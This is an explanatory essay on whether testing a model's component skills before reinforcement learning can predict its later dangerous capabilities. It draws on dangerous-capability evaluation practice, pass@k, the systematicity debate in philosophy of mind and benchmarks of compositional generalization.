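# Can tests of component skills before reinforcement learning predict a model's later dangerous capabilities?

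## What is the proposal, and what must be understood first?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out, or substantially assist, seriously harmful activity, such as attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Developers of large language models use the results to help decide how tightly to guard a model and whether to release it. In an end-to-end test, a model gets credit only for completing the whole task. A model that fails such a test early in its development usually goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It may then pass the same test. The proposal is therefore that evaluators also test the separate steps of a dangerous task before RL begins, and treat mastery of the steps as a warning that the model may later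 be able to complete the whole task.

Set out as an argument, the proposal has three premises:

1. Dangerous tasks are chains of simpler skills.
2. RL can teach a model to chain skills that it already has.
3. A base model's failure on the whole chain therefore says little about what the model will do after RL.

A base model is a language model that has had its general training on text but not yet the training that makes it an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. The conclusion is that evaluators should test the links.

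The first premise is nearly trivial if it means only that one can divide a task into steps. For the argument to work, the steps must cover everything the task demands, so that choosing and ordering them takes little extra skill. The question of why separate skills should imply a combined skill comes from the philosophy of mind. Experiments are needed to test whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and whether mastering every component skill is enough.

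Direct evidence supports the second premise. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL taught a model to combine text-editing functions it had learned separately. How widely the premise holds depends on whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and on the conditions under which it teaches a model to chain skills.

The third premise does not follow from the second alone. RL might teach chaining mainly to models that already complete the whole chain occasionally, in which case an end-to-end score over enough attempts would be informative. The premise therefore depends on which measurements of a base model predict the gain from RL, and on how much of a model's capability evaluations miss before further training. Even if end-to-end scores predict the gain poorly, the conclusion also requires that component scores predict it well.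 *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a controlled result that supports this. Among models with similar scores on a composite task before RL, the one with all the component skills nearly doubled its score, while those without the full set gained almost nothing. What developers should do about this also depends on how current tests already use component tasks.

### The stages of training

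Developers train a language model in stages, and "before RL" refers to a point in that sequence. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected body of data. Post-training covers everything afterwards. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and RL tends to come late.

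*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for an openly released family of models. The team pretrained the larger, 32-billion-parameter version on about 5.5 trillion tokens. They then mid-trained it on batches of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and used a further 100 billion tokens to teach it to handle long documents. To make a reasoning model, they applied SFT on worked-out solutions, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, including roughly nine days of post-training. A test of the base model would therefore have given only about nine days' warning before the reasoning model was finished.

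In RL with a checker, the model samples a group of answers to one problem, and a program checks each answer, typically as right or wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody shows the model a correct answer, so it has to produce one itself at least occasionally. If every answer in the group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Much of the dispute about the second premise stems from this detail.

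Two features of current practice make it unclear what counts as "before RL". First, a "base model" may already have practised some of what post-training rewards. The Olmo team, for example, put instructions and written-out reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages. Second, the stages can repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as SFT, RL, SFT and RL again, with the second round of SFT using the best outputs from the first round of RL. An evaluator following the proposal would have to specify when in this sequence to run the test. The choice matters more than it once did because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra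 computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

### What an evaluation decides

Developers use the results to apply rules they wrote for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* calls for evaluations during development and before deployment to detect whether a model has reached set thresholds. According to a commentary on that document, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reaching the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, if the company deploys the model externally, safeguards against misuse. In AI self-improvement, it triggers only security controls. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Anthropic's original policy also tied required protections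 to levels of capability, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have those protections ready in time. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026.

Under rules of this kind, an evaluation that underestimates a model leaves it with lighter protection than it needs, while one that overestimates it wastes the developer's time and money. Component tests tend to overestimate a model, since it may master every step and never combine them. End-to-end tests of a base model tend to underestimate it, and any elicitation gap (the difference between what an evaluation measured and what better prompting, tools or training would bring out) adds to the underestimate.

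"Uplift" has two meanings in this field. Capability uplift is the improvement in a model's own performance from post-training. Uplift to human users is how much better a person does with the model than without it. User uplift was the concern when several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the developers could not exclude the possibility that these models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A model with strong component skills may help someone even before any RL, because a person can combine those skills when the model cannot. The proposal is about capability uplift, meaning what the model will later do without such a person.

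### Counting attempts: pass@k

Because RL works on whatever the model occasionally gets right, a single attempt per problem reveals too little. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Evaluators could draw k answers and see whether any passes, but the result would vary a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

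pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain only wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 10 answers and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them miss both correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A tempting shortcut takes the observed success rate of 0.2 and computes 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. The shortcut is too low on average, which is why Chen and colleagues reject it. For a set of problems, evaluators average the estimates.

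Scores at small and large k can differ widely. The largest model in that study, an early code-writing system called Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100. On one problem, each answer had a 0.5% chance of being correct, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires the answers to be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and n to be reasonably large relative to k. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Guessing inflates pass@k on tasks with few possible answers.

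*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes full-solution support, which is how often a model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, from component coverage, which is how reliably it performs each step when told which one to apply. Qu estimates full-solution support with pass@k. A score of zero needs careful interpretation because, as Qu notes, no finite sample can distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. If 200 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an RL run that sampled 10,000 answers would produce about 150 correct ones to reinforce.

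### The simplest prediction for a chain

If a model succeeds at each step of a task with a known probability, the simplest prediction of its success on the whole task is the product of those probabilities. Five steps at 0.9 give 0.59, and ten give 0.35. Raising the success rate on each of five steps from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles each rate, but it raises predicted success on the whole task from 0.03 to 0.59, almost nineteenfold. An end-to-end score can therefore stay near zero while the component skills improve substantially, and then rise steeply.

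Repeated attempts can reveal some abilities that a single attempt would probably miss. A chain of steps with an overall success rate of 0.03 has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so measuring pass@100 would probably detect it. But a chain of twenty steps, each with a success rate of 0.5, succeeds only about once in a million tries, so in practice only testing the steps separately would reveal any ability.

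Early measurements roughly followed the product rule. Chen and colleagues asked Codex to write programs that chained simple text operations, and the pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to task length for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord found that this roughly fitted results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering.

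The product rule assumes that the steps fail independently, that the agent never recovers from an error, and that choosing and joining the steps adds no failures. If failures aren't independent, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time can give any overall success rate from 50%, if no two failures ever occur in the same attempt, to 90%, if they always occur together. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on chains of up to 20 subtasks in which a model sends requests to simulated web services, for example to renew an expired access token or repair a rejected request. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the rule predicts that it would pass 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, since a model could pass a chain without completing every earlier subtask. The rest may well be due to correlation,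 because a model that copes with the early part of a chain tends to cope with the later part too.

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same curve, because successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. In the run data that Zhao examined, no model showed a clearly declining rate, though the analysis rests on assumptions that those data cannot verify.

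*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives discouraging evidence about how well agents recover from errors. The researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct an error and go on to succeed.

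The difficulty added by choosing and joining steps matters most for the proposal. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, concludes that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the combined task. This could happen even if joining the steps added no difficulty, because multiplying the steps' success rates also predicts low success for long chains of fairly reliable steps. Only a success rate below that product would suggest added difficulty.

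Suppose one model performs each of five steps with probability 0.9 but makes each of the four transitions between them with probability 0.5. Its success rate on the whole task is about 0.04. A second model always makes the transitions but performs each step with probability 0.5, so its success rate is about 0.03. An end-to-end test would hardly distinguish the two models, but a component test would. If RL fixed only the transitions, the first model's success rate would rise to 0.59 and the second's would not change.

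## Why would separate skills imply a combined skill?

Component tests can warn of a combined skill only if having the separate skills makes the combined skill likely. One reason to expect this is an influential argument in the philosophy of mind that related abilities occur together. Another is a psychological theory of how practice merges small steps into larger procedures.

### The argument from systematicity

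Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, were arguing about the human mind. Their opponents, the connectionists, modelled the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections that change with learning. Today's language models are far larger networks of this general type. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view, on which thinking operates on symbols that have parts, much as sentences have words. Their argument runs as follows:

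1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The same holds throughout thought: the ability to think one thing brings with it the ability to think others with a related structure. This property is systematicity.
3. Structured representations explain it. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of parts standing for John, loving and Mary, then whoever has that thought already has the parts of the reversed one.
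4. A network without structured representations does not guarantee it. One unit could stand for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and a network could have the first without the second.
5. So the mind, at the level of thought, is not a network of that kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare an unsystematic mind to a traveller with a phrase book, who can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expect that if you can teach an animal to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can teach it to pick the reverse. They present this as a bet, without experiments. They make the same argument about inference, where a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer it from "P and Q".

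Productivity is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences or thoughts with finite means. A sceptic can deny that anyone has this ability, since nobody produces or understands more than a finite number. Systematicity avoids this objection because it concerns short, ordinary sentences. Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are the exception. Knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kick the bucket". A dangerous task could resemble an idiom if one of its steps required something different within the task than in a separate test.

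Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. *From Frege to chatGPT*, a 2024 review, therefore presents their case as a dilemma: either networks cannot reproduce these features of thought, or they do so by implementing a symbol system and so offer no alternative to the symbolic theory. An evaluator does not need to settle this dispute, because a model that completes a dangerous task is equally dangerous however it represents the steps.

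### Structure inside networks

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) recounts that Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, agreed that getting systematicity out of a network takes considerable ingenuity. His solution gives each word a list of numbers and does the same for each role, such as the one who loves or the one who is loved. Multiplying every number in a word's list by every number in its role's list produces a grid that binds the word to the role, and the sum of these grids represents the sentence.

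Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the lover be (1, 0) and the loved (0, 1). If we ignore the verb and draw a grid with words as rows and roles as columns, "John loves Mary" has ones in the top left and bottom right, and "Mary loves John" has them in the top right and bottom left. Adding the lists for John and Mary would give (1, 1) for both sentences, so the sum wouldn't show who loves whom.

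Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument would also apply to networks that implement symbol systems, which everyone agrees can represent structure. Chalmers traced the error to their main example, in which a single fixed unit represented each concept. If a pattern across many units represents a concept, the pattern can vary with the concept's role in the sentence.

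Chalmers also tested whether a network could use such structure without first breaking the sentence into its parts. One network learned to compress 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive versions into patterns over 13 units. A second network learned from 75 pairs to turn the active patterns into the passive ones. It then converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and conversion from passive to active worked equally well. The test was easy in some respects, because the sentences all had the same form and the first network had already seen every one of them. Chalmers also conceded that people learn the passive without needing to see more than half of all possible sentences. Still, the result was a counterexample to the claim that a network must represent the parts explicitly to operate on the structure.

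Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, had made that claim in reply to Smolensky. They also raised a harder objection, that showing a network *can* be systematic does not explain why minds *must* be. A designer could wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" exactly when it represents "Mary loves John", but could just as easily link the first sentence to something unrelated. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of four sentences. A list of the four would produce perfectly systematic behaviour but would not explain why every speaker has all four.

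Chalmers answered that rewiring a human brain could also destroy its systematicity, yet nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. On this view, connectionists need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and then explain why normal development reliably produces it. In 1993 they had candidates for the property but no such explanation. For a language model, training takes the place of development, so experiments can investigate whether the property appears.

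The classical view also has trouble meeting the demand for a guarantee. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Aizawa's argument that symbols with parts do not guarantee systematicity, since a symbol system could have a rule that allows only one particular name to come first in a sentence. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a rule is an extra complication, so symbol systems are systematic by default. Their reply is reasonable, but it supports only a strong tendency toward systematicity, not a strict guarantee.

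Evaluators observe behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) focuses on this distinction. If models with the separate skills usually acquired the combined one, evaluators could issue a warning without a guarantee that every model would. But without an explanation for the pattern, they would have less reason to expect it to hold for a new model trained differently.

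### Is human thought that systematic?

*On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (Johnson, 2004) criticizes the argument's second step. It takes systematicity to mean that words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence, and shows that English does not meet this definition. For example, "put" and "stow" are both verbs, but "John stowed his gear" is grammatical and "John put his gear" is not. Similarly, "show Martha the book" is grammatical, but "describe Martha the book" is not.

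Johnson argues that defending the claim by saying "put" and "stow" belong to different kinds makes it trivial. Even a network that accepts "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John" would be systematic if John and Sue counted as different kinds of word. Component tests have the same problem. The claim that "the model can combine skills of this kind" predicts nothing unless someone specifies which skills are of the same kind before seeing the results.

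Johnson's examples are stronger evidence against the claim that language is systematic than against the claim that thought is. English speakers understand "describe Martha the book" even though they would not say it. About thought, Johnson argues mainly that the evidence for systematicity comes from language, and adds that people can imagine a small box inside a large glass sphere but not the large sphere inside the small box. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) defends the original challenge against those who deny that thought is systematic. Johnson's criticism is a stronger objection to the broad claim that all abilities come in families than to the narrow claim about John and Mary, and the proposal to test component skills would need something closer to the broad claim.

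### How practice merges steps

*Acquisition of cognitive skill* (Anderson, 1982) describes how people turn knowledge about a task into skill at it. In the first, declarative stage, the learner holds facts about the task and has to interpret them while working. In the later, procedural stage, the knowledge is part of the procedure itself. Anderson represents procedures as productions, which are rules that trigger an action when a condition holds. With practice, composition merges a sequence of productions into one, and proceduralization builds the relevant facts into the productions, so the learner no longer has to consult those facts.

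A learner driver, for example, might begin with separate rules for pressing the clutch, moving the gear lever and releasing the clutch. After enough practice, one rule for changing gear could replace all three. Yuan and colleagues use this account of human learning to interpret their finding that RL taught a model to combine text-editing functions.

Composition needs an existing sequence. The driver can merge the three actions because an instructor, or trial and error, has already put them in order. Anderson's theory therefore explains how a clumsy procedure becomes fluent better than it explains how a learner discovers one. This supports the view that RL helps most when a model already completes the whole chain occasionally.

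### From sentences to procedures

Even if systematicity held perfectly, an evaluator could not use it to infer that a model can do a dangerous task from the fact that it can do each step. Systematicity implies that someone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", but that person can already combine a verb with two names. The evaluator knows only that the model has the separate skills and needs to find out whether it can combine them at all.

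Fodor and Pylyshyn say that systematicity belongs to the grammar of a language and not to its vocabulary, since people learn words largely independently of one another. Component skills are more like vocabulary. A model could have every one of them and still lack the equivalent of grammar, which is the ability to choose the right steps, put them in order and pass the result of each to the next. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) identifies this coordination as the harder part of using software tools. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both.

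Success on a short chain of steps also does not establish success on a long one. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt inferences that share a logical form but differ in complexity. For example, one can infer A from "A or B" and "not B", and also from "A or B or C or D or E" and the denial of the last four. They write that a mind able to make only the shorter inference would be neither very surprising nor very interesting. A chain of twenty steps may differ from a chain of two in the same way.

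### Competence and performance

Productivity has more to do with length. A person who knows how to add could in principle add numbers of any size, but in practice people make mistakes and run out of time. Linguists call the underlying knowledge "competence" and what a person manages on a given occasion "performance". Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for the distinction is that people often do better with more time, motivation, or pencil and paper, none of which teaches them anything about their language.

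Fodor and Pylyshyn's dispute with the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland illustrates the distinction. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence against an unlimited ability to nest one clause inside another. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, pointing out that people easily follow other sentences with repeated nesting, such as those about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat.

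A base model may likewise fail a long task because it lacks the competence to join the steps, or because something limits its performance, such as losing track of an earlier result. To investigate, evaluators can leave the model's weights unchanged and give it more room to write out its working, a place to keep notes, or more attempts. If it then succeeds, it already had the competence, provided the help didn't supply part of the skill under test. A written list of the steps in order would do that, while a blank notebook would only help the model keep track of its results.

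The distinction between competence and performance can also be abused, because anyone convinced that a model has a dangerous competence can blame every failure on performance. To make the claim testable, an evaluator would have to specify in advance what change should turn failure into success, such as more working space or a certain amount of RL.

### What component tests could predict

If models were fully systematic, a model that succeeded on one chain of steps would also succeed on any other chain of the same structure and similar length, provided it had mastered the steps. Evaluators could therefore test the dangerous steps separately and give the model a harmless chain with the same structure as the dangerous one. They would need the harmless chain because scores on the separate steps wouldn't show whether the model could join them. Passing both tests would show that the model had the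 competence for the dangerous task, even if it had never attempted it.

If models were not systematic at all, component tests would mislead. A model might master every step but never combine them. It might also have memorised the whole procedure and complete it while failing tests of the individual steps. Evaluators would then have to test each dangerous task directly.

Recent reviews suggest something in between. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that networks still combine familiar parts less well than people do, though people are imperfect at it too and the gap is "smaller than ever before". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like compositionality. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude much the same about a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained specifically to combine parts.

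If models are partly systematic, the value of a component test depends on how reliably the models join steps, which evaluators would have to measure separately. The model in the earlier example, with strong steps and weak transitions, succeeded at the whole task only about 4% of the time. If it made each transition as reliably as it performs each step, with probability 0.9, it would succeed about 39% of the time with the same component scores.

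## What do tests of compositional generalization show?

Tests of compositional generalization measure how reliably a neural network performs correctly on new combinations of parts that it learned separately or in other combinations.

### Holding out combinations

To build a benchmark, researchers put every part into the training data but hold out some of the combinations. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), for example, uses 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. A network trains on every fact and on questions that join two facts, such as where Barack's wife was born, but 5% of the facts never appear in these training questions. The test questions use those held-out facts in the same kind of join, so the network can't pass by remembering questions from training.

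*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known early benchmark of this type. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump around left after jump twice" means jumping twice, then turning left and jumping four times over, because "after" puts the second half of the command first. The correct output therefore has ten actions. In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations.

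Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were then the standard tool for machine translation. When the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. In the test on new commands containing "jump", the best score was 1.2%. When the networks trained only on sequences of up to 22 actions, the best score on commands that required 24 or more was 20.8%.

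Training on a few combined commands greatly improved accuracy on others. When Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the other "jump" commands rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Networks with good scores could still make strange errors. One correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

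These results are now out of date. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) soon argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. A network described in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did substantially better than earlier recurrent networks on the "jump" test. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got a large language model to solve at least 99% of SCAN, including the long commands, with a prompt containing 14 examples. The prompt showed the model how to split a command into parts and translate them in order, so it supplied some of the skill that SCAN was meant to test.

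Two benchmarks from 2020 went beyond SCAN's miniature language. COGS asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas, and a noun that appears only as a subject in training may appear as an object in the test. Networks scored at least 96% on familiar types of sentence and 16% to 35% on the new combinations. CFQ uses questions to a database, with training and test sets calculated to contain the same parts in similar proportions but in combinations that differ as much as possible. Networks that scored above 95% on a random split scored below 20% on this one. Later, a language model prompted to break the questions down scored about 95% on CFQ.

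*Compositionality decomposed* (2019), by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, divided compositional generalization into five properties that researchers can test separately. These properties include recombining known parts, handling longer inputs than those in training, and treating synonyms alike.

### Training a network to combine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network specifically to combine parts. The instructions used invented words such as "dax" and "fep", and the answers were sequences of coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", the answer to "dax fep" is three red circles. The meanings changed from one training puzzle to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. The network had to work them out from a few examples and apply them to new instructions. On the same type of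 puzzle, people answered correctly about 81% of the time and the network about 82%.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the training method neither guarantees systematic behaviour nor explains it when it occurs. They also find that the results depend heavily on details of the training puzzles and that the network makes unsystematic errors. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* gives further examples of such errors.

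The range of puzzles matters most for the proposal to test component skills. *From Frege to chatGPT* explains that each puzzle requires the network to handle combinations that are new within that puzzle, but all the puzzles come from one familiar family. The network did not generalize to puzzles outside that family. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce an ability to combine parts in a network with no built-in symbols, but that this ability may extend no further than the kinds of combination the network practised.

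### Two facts in one question

Ofir Press and colleagues tested composition in large language models by measuring what they called the compositionality gap. They asked GPT-3 models questions that require combining two facts, and also asked about each fact separately. The gap is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it answers both separate questions correctly. It stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew, because larger models answered more of the single-fact questions correctly but combined the facts no more reliably.

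If a model knows both facts, always gives the same answer to the same question, and has no added difficulty joining the facts, the product rule predicts a gap of zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test close to these conditions. Three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters each answered nearly every part of 20 two-fact questions correctly. The rule therefore predicts 19 or 20 correct joint answers per model, but they gave 11 or 12. A typical error was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

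Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in larger models, using four tasks such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement from 70 to 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

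Some of the gap arises because a model may answer a question correctly once without knowing the fact reliably. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the dates and order of events, and counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered several differently worded questions about it. Three models that knew individual facts almost equally well differed widely on questions joining two of them. Qwen3-8B, which had gone through RL, got none wrong, while a model fine-tuned to imitate written reasoning got 47% wrong. These figures rest on only 17 to 25 questions per model, and the models differ in more than their post-training. Every model that could be tested on questions joining eight facts failed at least 75% of them. Allowing the models to write out their reasoning cut failures by a factor of three to five.

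Studies of how the networks work internally suggest why writing down the linking fact helps. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves that fact, such as Denmark, but its later layers fail to use it. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also identifies the second step as the bottleneck and reports that greater size mainly improves the first. If the model writes down "Denmark", the word becomes part of its input, and the second step becomes an ordinary question about a capital city.

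A model's ability to combine facts also depends on its training data. In a controlled experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but it could not say when the person's friend was born if its training had included no questions that combined such facts about those people. The compositionality gap therefore persists in models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning shrinks the gap a great deal, but did not eliminate it in the reasoning models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested.

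### Longer computations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied tasks with many more steps: multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two that are next to each other. They drew each task as a computation graph, in which every node is an intermediate result and arrows connect it to the results it depends on. For example, to multiply 7 by 49, you calculate 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then calculate 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. The length of the longest path through the graph measures how many steps must be done in sequence.

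GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Occasional errors on single steps could explain that score, even if the model had no trouble combining steps. If the calculation took 20 operations, getting each one right 97.4% of the time would be enough to produce it. Dziri and colleagues found stronger evidence of trouble combining steps when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps gave the same pattern. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations seen in training, and suggested that this type of network might be inherently limited on complex tasks.

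The scores are out of date, and three-digit multiplication is no longer a serious test for leading models. More recent reasoning models still become less accurate as problems get longer. For *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 questions, each in 30 versions that required from 1 to 30 repetitions of the same operation. They tested ten reasoning models, none of them a leading commercial system, and accuracy fell in all ten as the number of repetitions rose. But the product rule also predicts such a decline.

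*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models can join steps. The researchers had a strong model divide mathematics problems into intermediate results, called milestones. They then gave six models each milestone separately and the whole problem with varying amounts of help. On 33% to 48% of the problems, a model solved every milestone separately but never solved the whole problem in eight attempts, even when given all the milestones and their answers. After the researchers removed problems with suspected grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

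Wang and colleagues kept only problems on which a base model had solved the milestones but failed the whole, so these percentages describe problems chosen to show the effect. Unreliable milestones cannot explain the failures, because the models had the milestone answers in context. But the researchers never tested the final step, which turns the milestones into a solution, because its answer would have revealed the answer to the whole problem. Some models may have lacked the skill for that step. An evaluator who divides a dangerous task into parts could also leave one untested, and would then mistake a missing skill for a failure to combine skills.

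Current leading models can also lose accuracy when tasks merely share a prompt. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took science questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several unrelated ones into one prompt. With ten questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each question fell by about 7 percentage points. The models also wrote less reasoning per question as the number of questions, k, grew. In the median case it shrank in proportion to k^−0.54, which leaves each of ten questions with about 29% of its usual reasoning. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, and putting them into smaller groups largely prevented the loss. These are therefore failures of performance rather than competence, and different prompting would reveal the ability.

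### Many skills at once

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested how many language skills a model can combine at once. From lists of 101 skills and 100 topics, they drew k skills and one topic at random, then asked the model to write a few sentences about the topic that illustrated all k skills. One prompt asked for at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an inference of the form "if P then Q; P; so Q". Another language model graded the answers. Most models of 2023 struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five.

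Choosing the skills and topic at random makes memorization unlikely, because picking five of 101 skills and one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion possible prompts. The researchers estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination of skills and topic that was not in its training data.

*Skill-Mix* grew out of a theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal about how such combinations could arise from scale alone. They assume that understanding any piece of text requires a random selection of basic skills. Under this assumption, a model that understands most text can handle most of the combinations in it. There are far more possible combinations than pieces of training text, so the model must be able to handle many that it never saw in training. The theory predicts that making a model ten times larger roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine.

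The product rule helps explain the doubling. If a model fails at each skill 1% of the time, it fails at a combination of five about 5% of the time. Halving the failure rate for each skill lets it combine ten skills with the same 5% risk. But the theory does not define what combining skills involves. It also assumes random combinations, which suits ordinary prose better than a technical procedure, which needs particular steps in a particular order. A procedure can also require passing a result from one step to the next, while fitting a metaphor and a red herring into one sentence does not.

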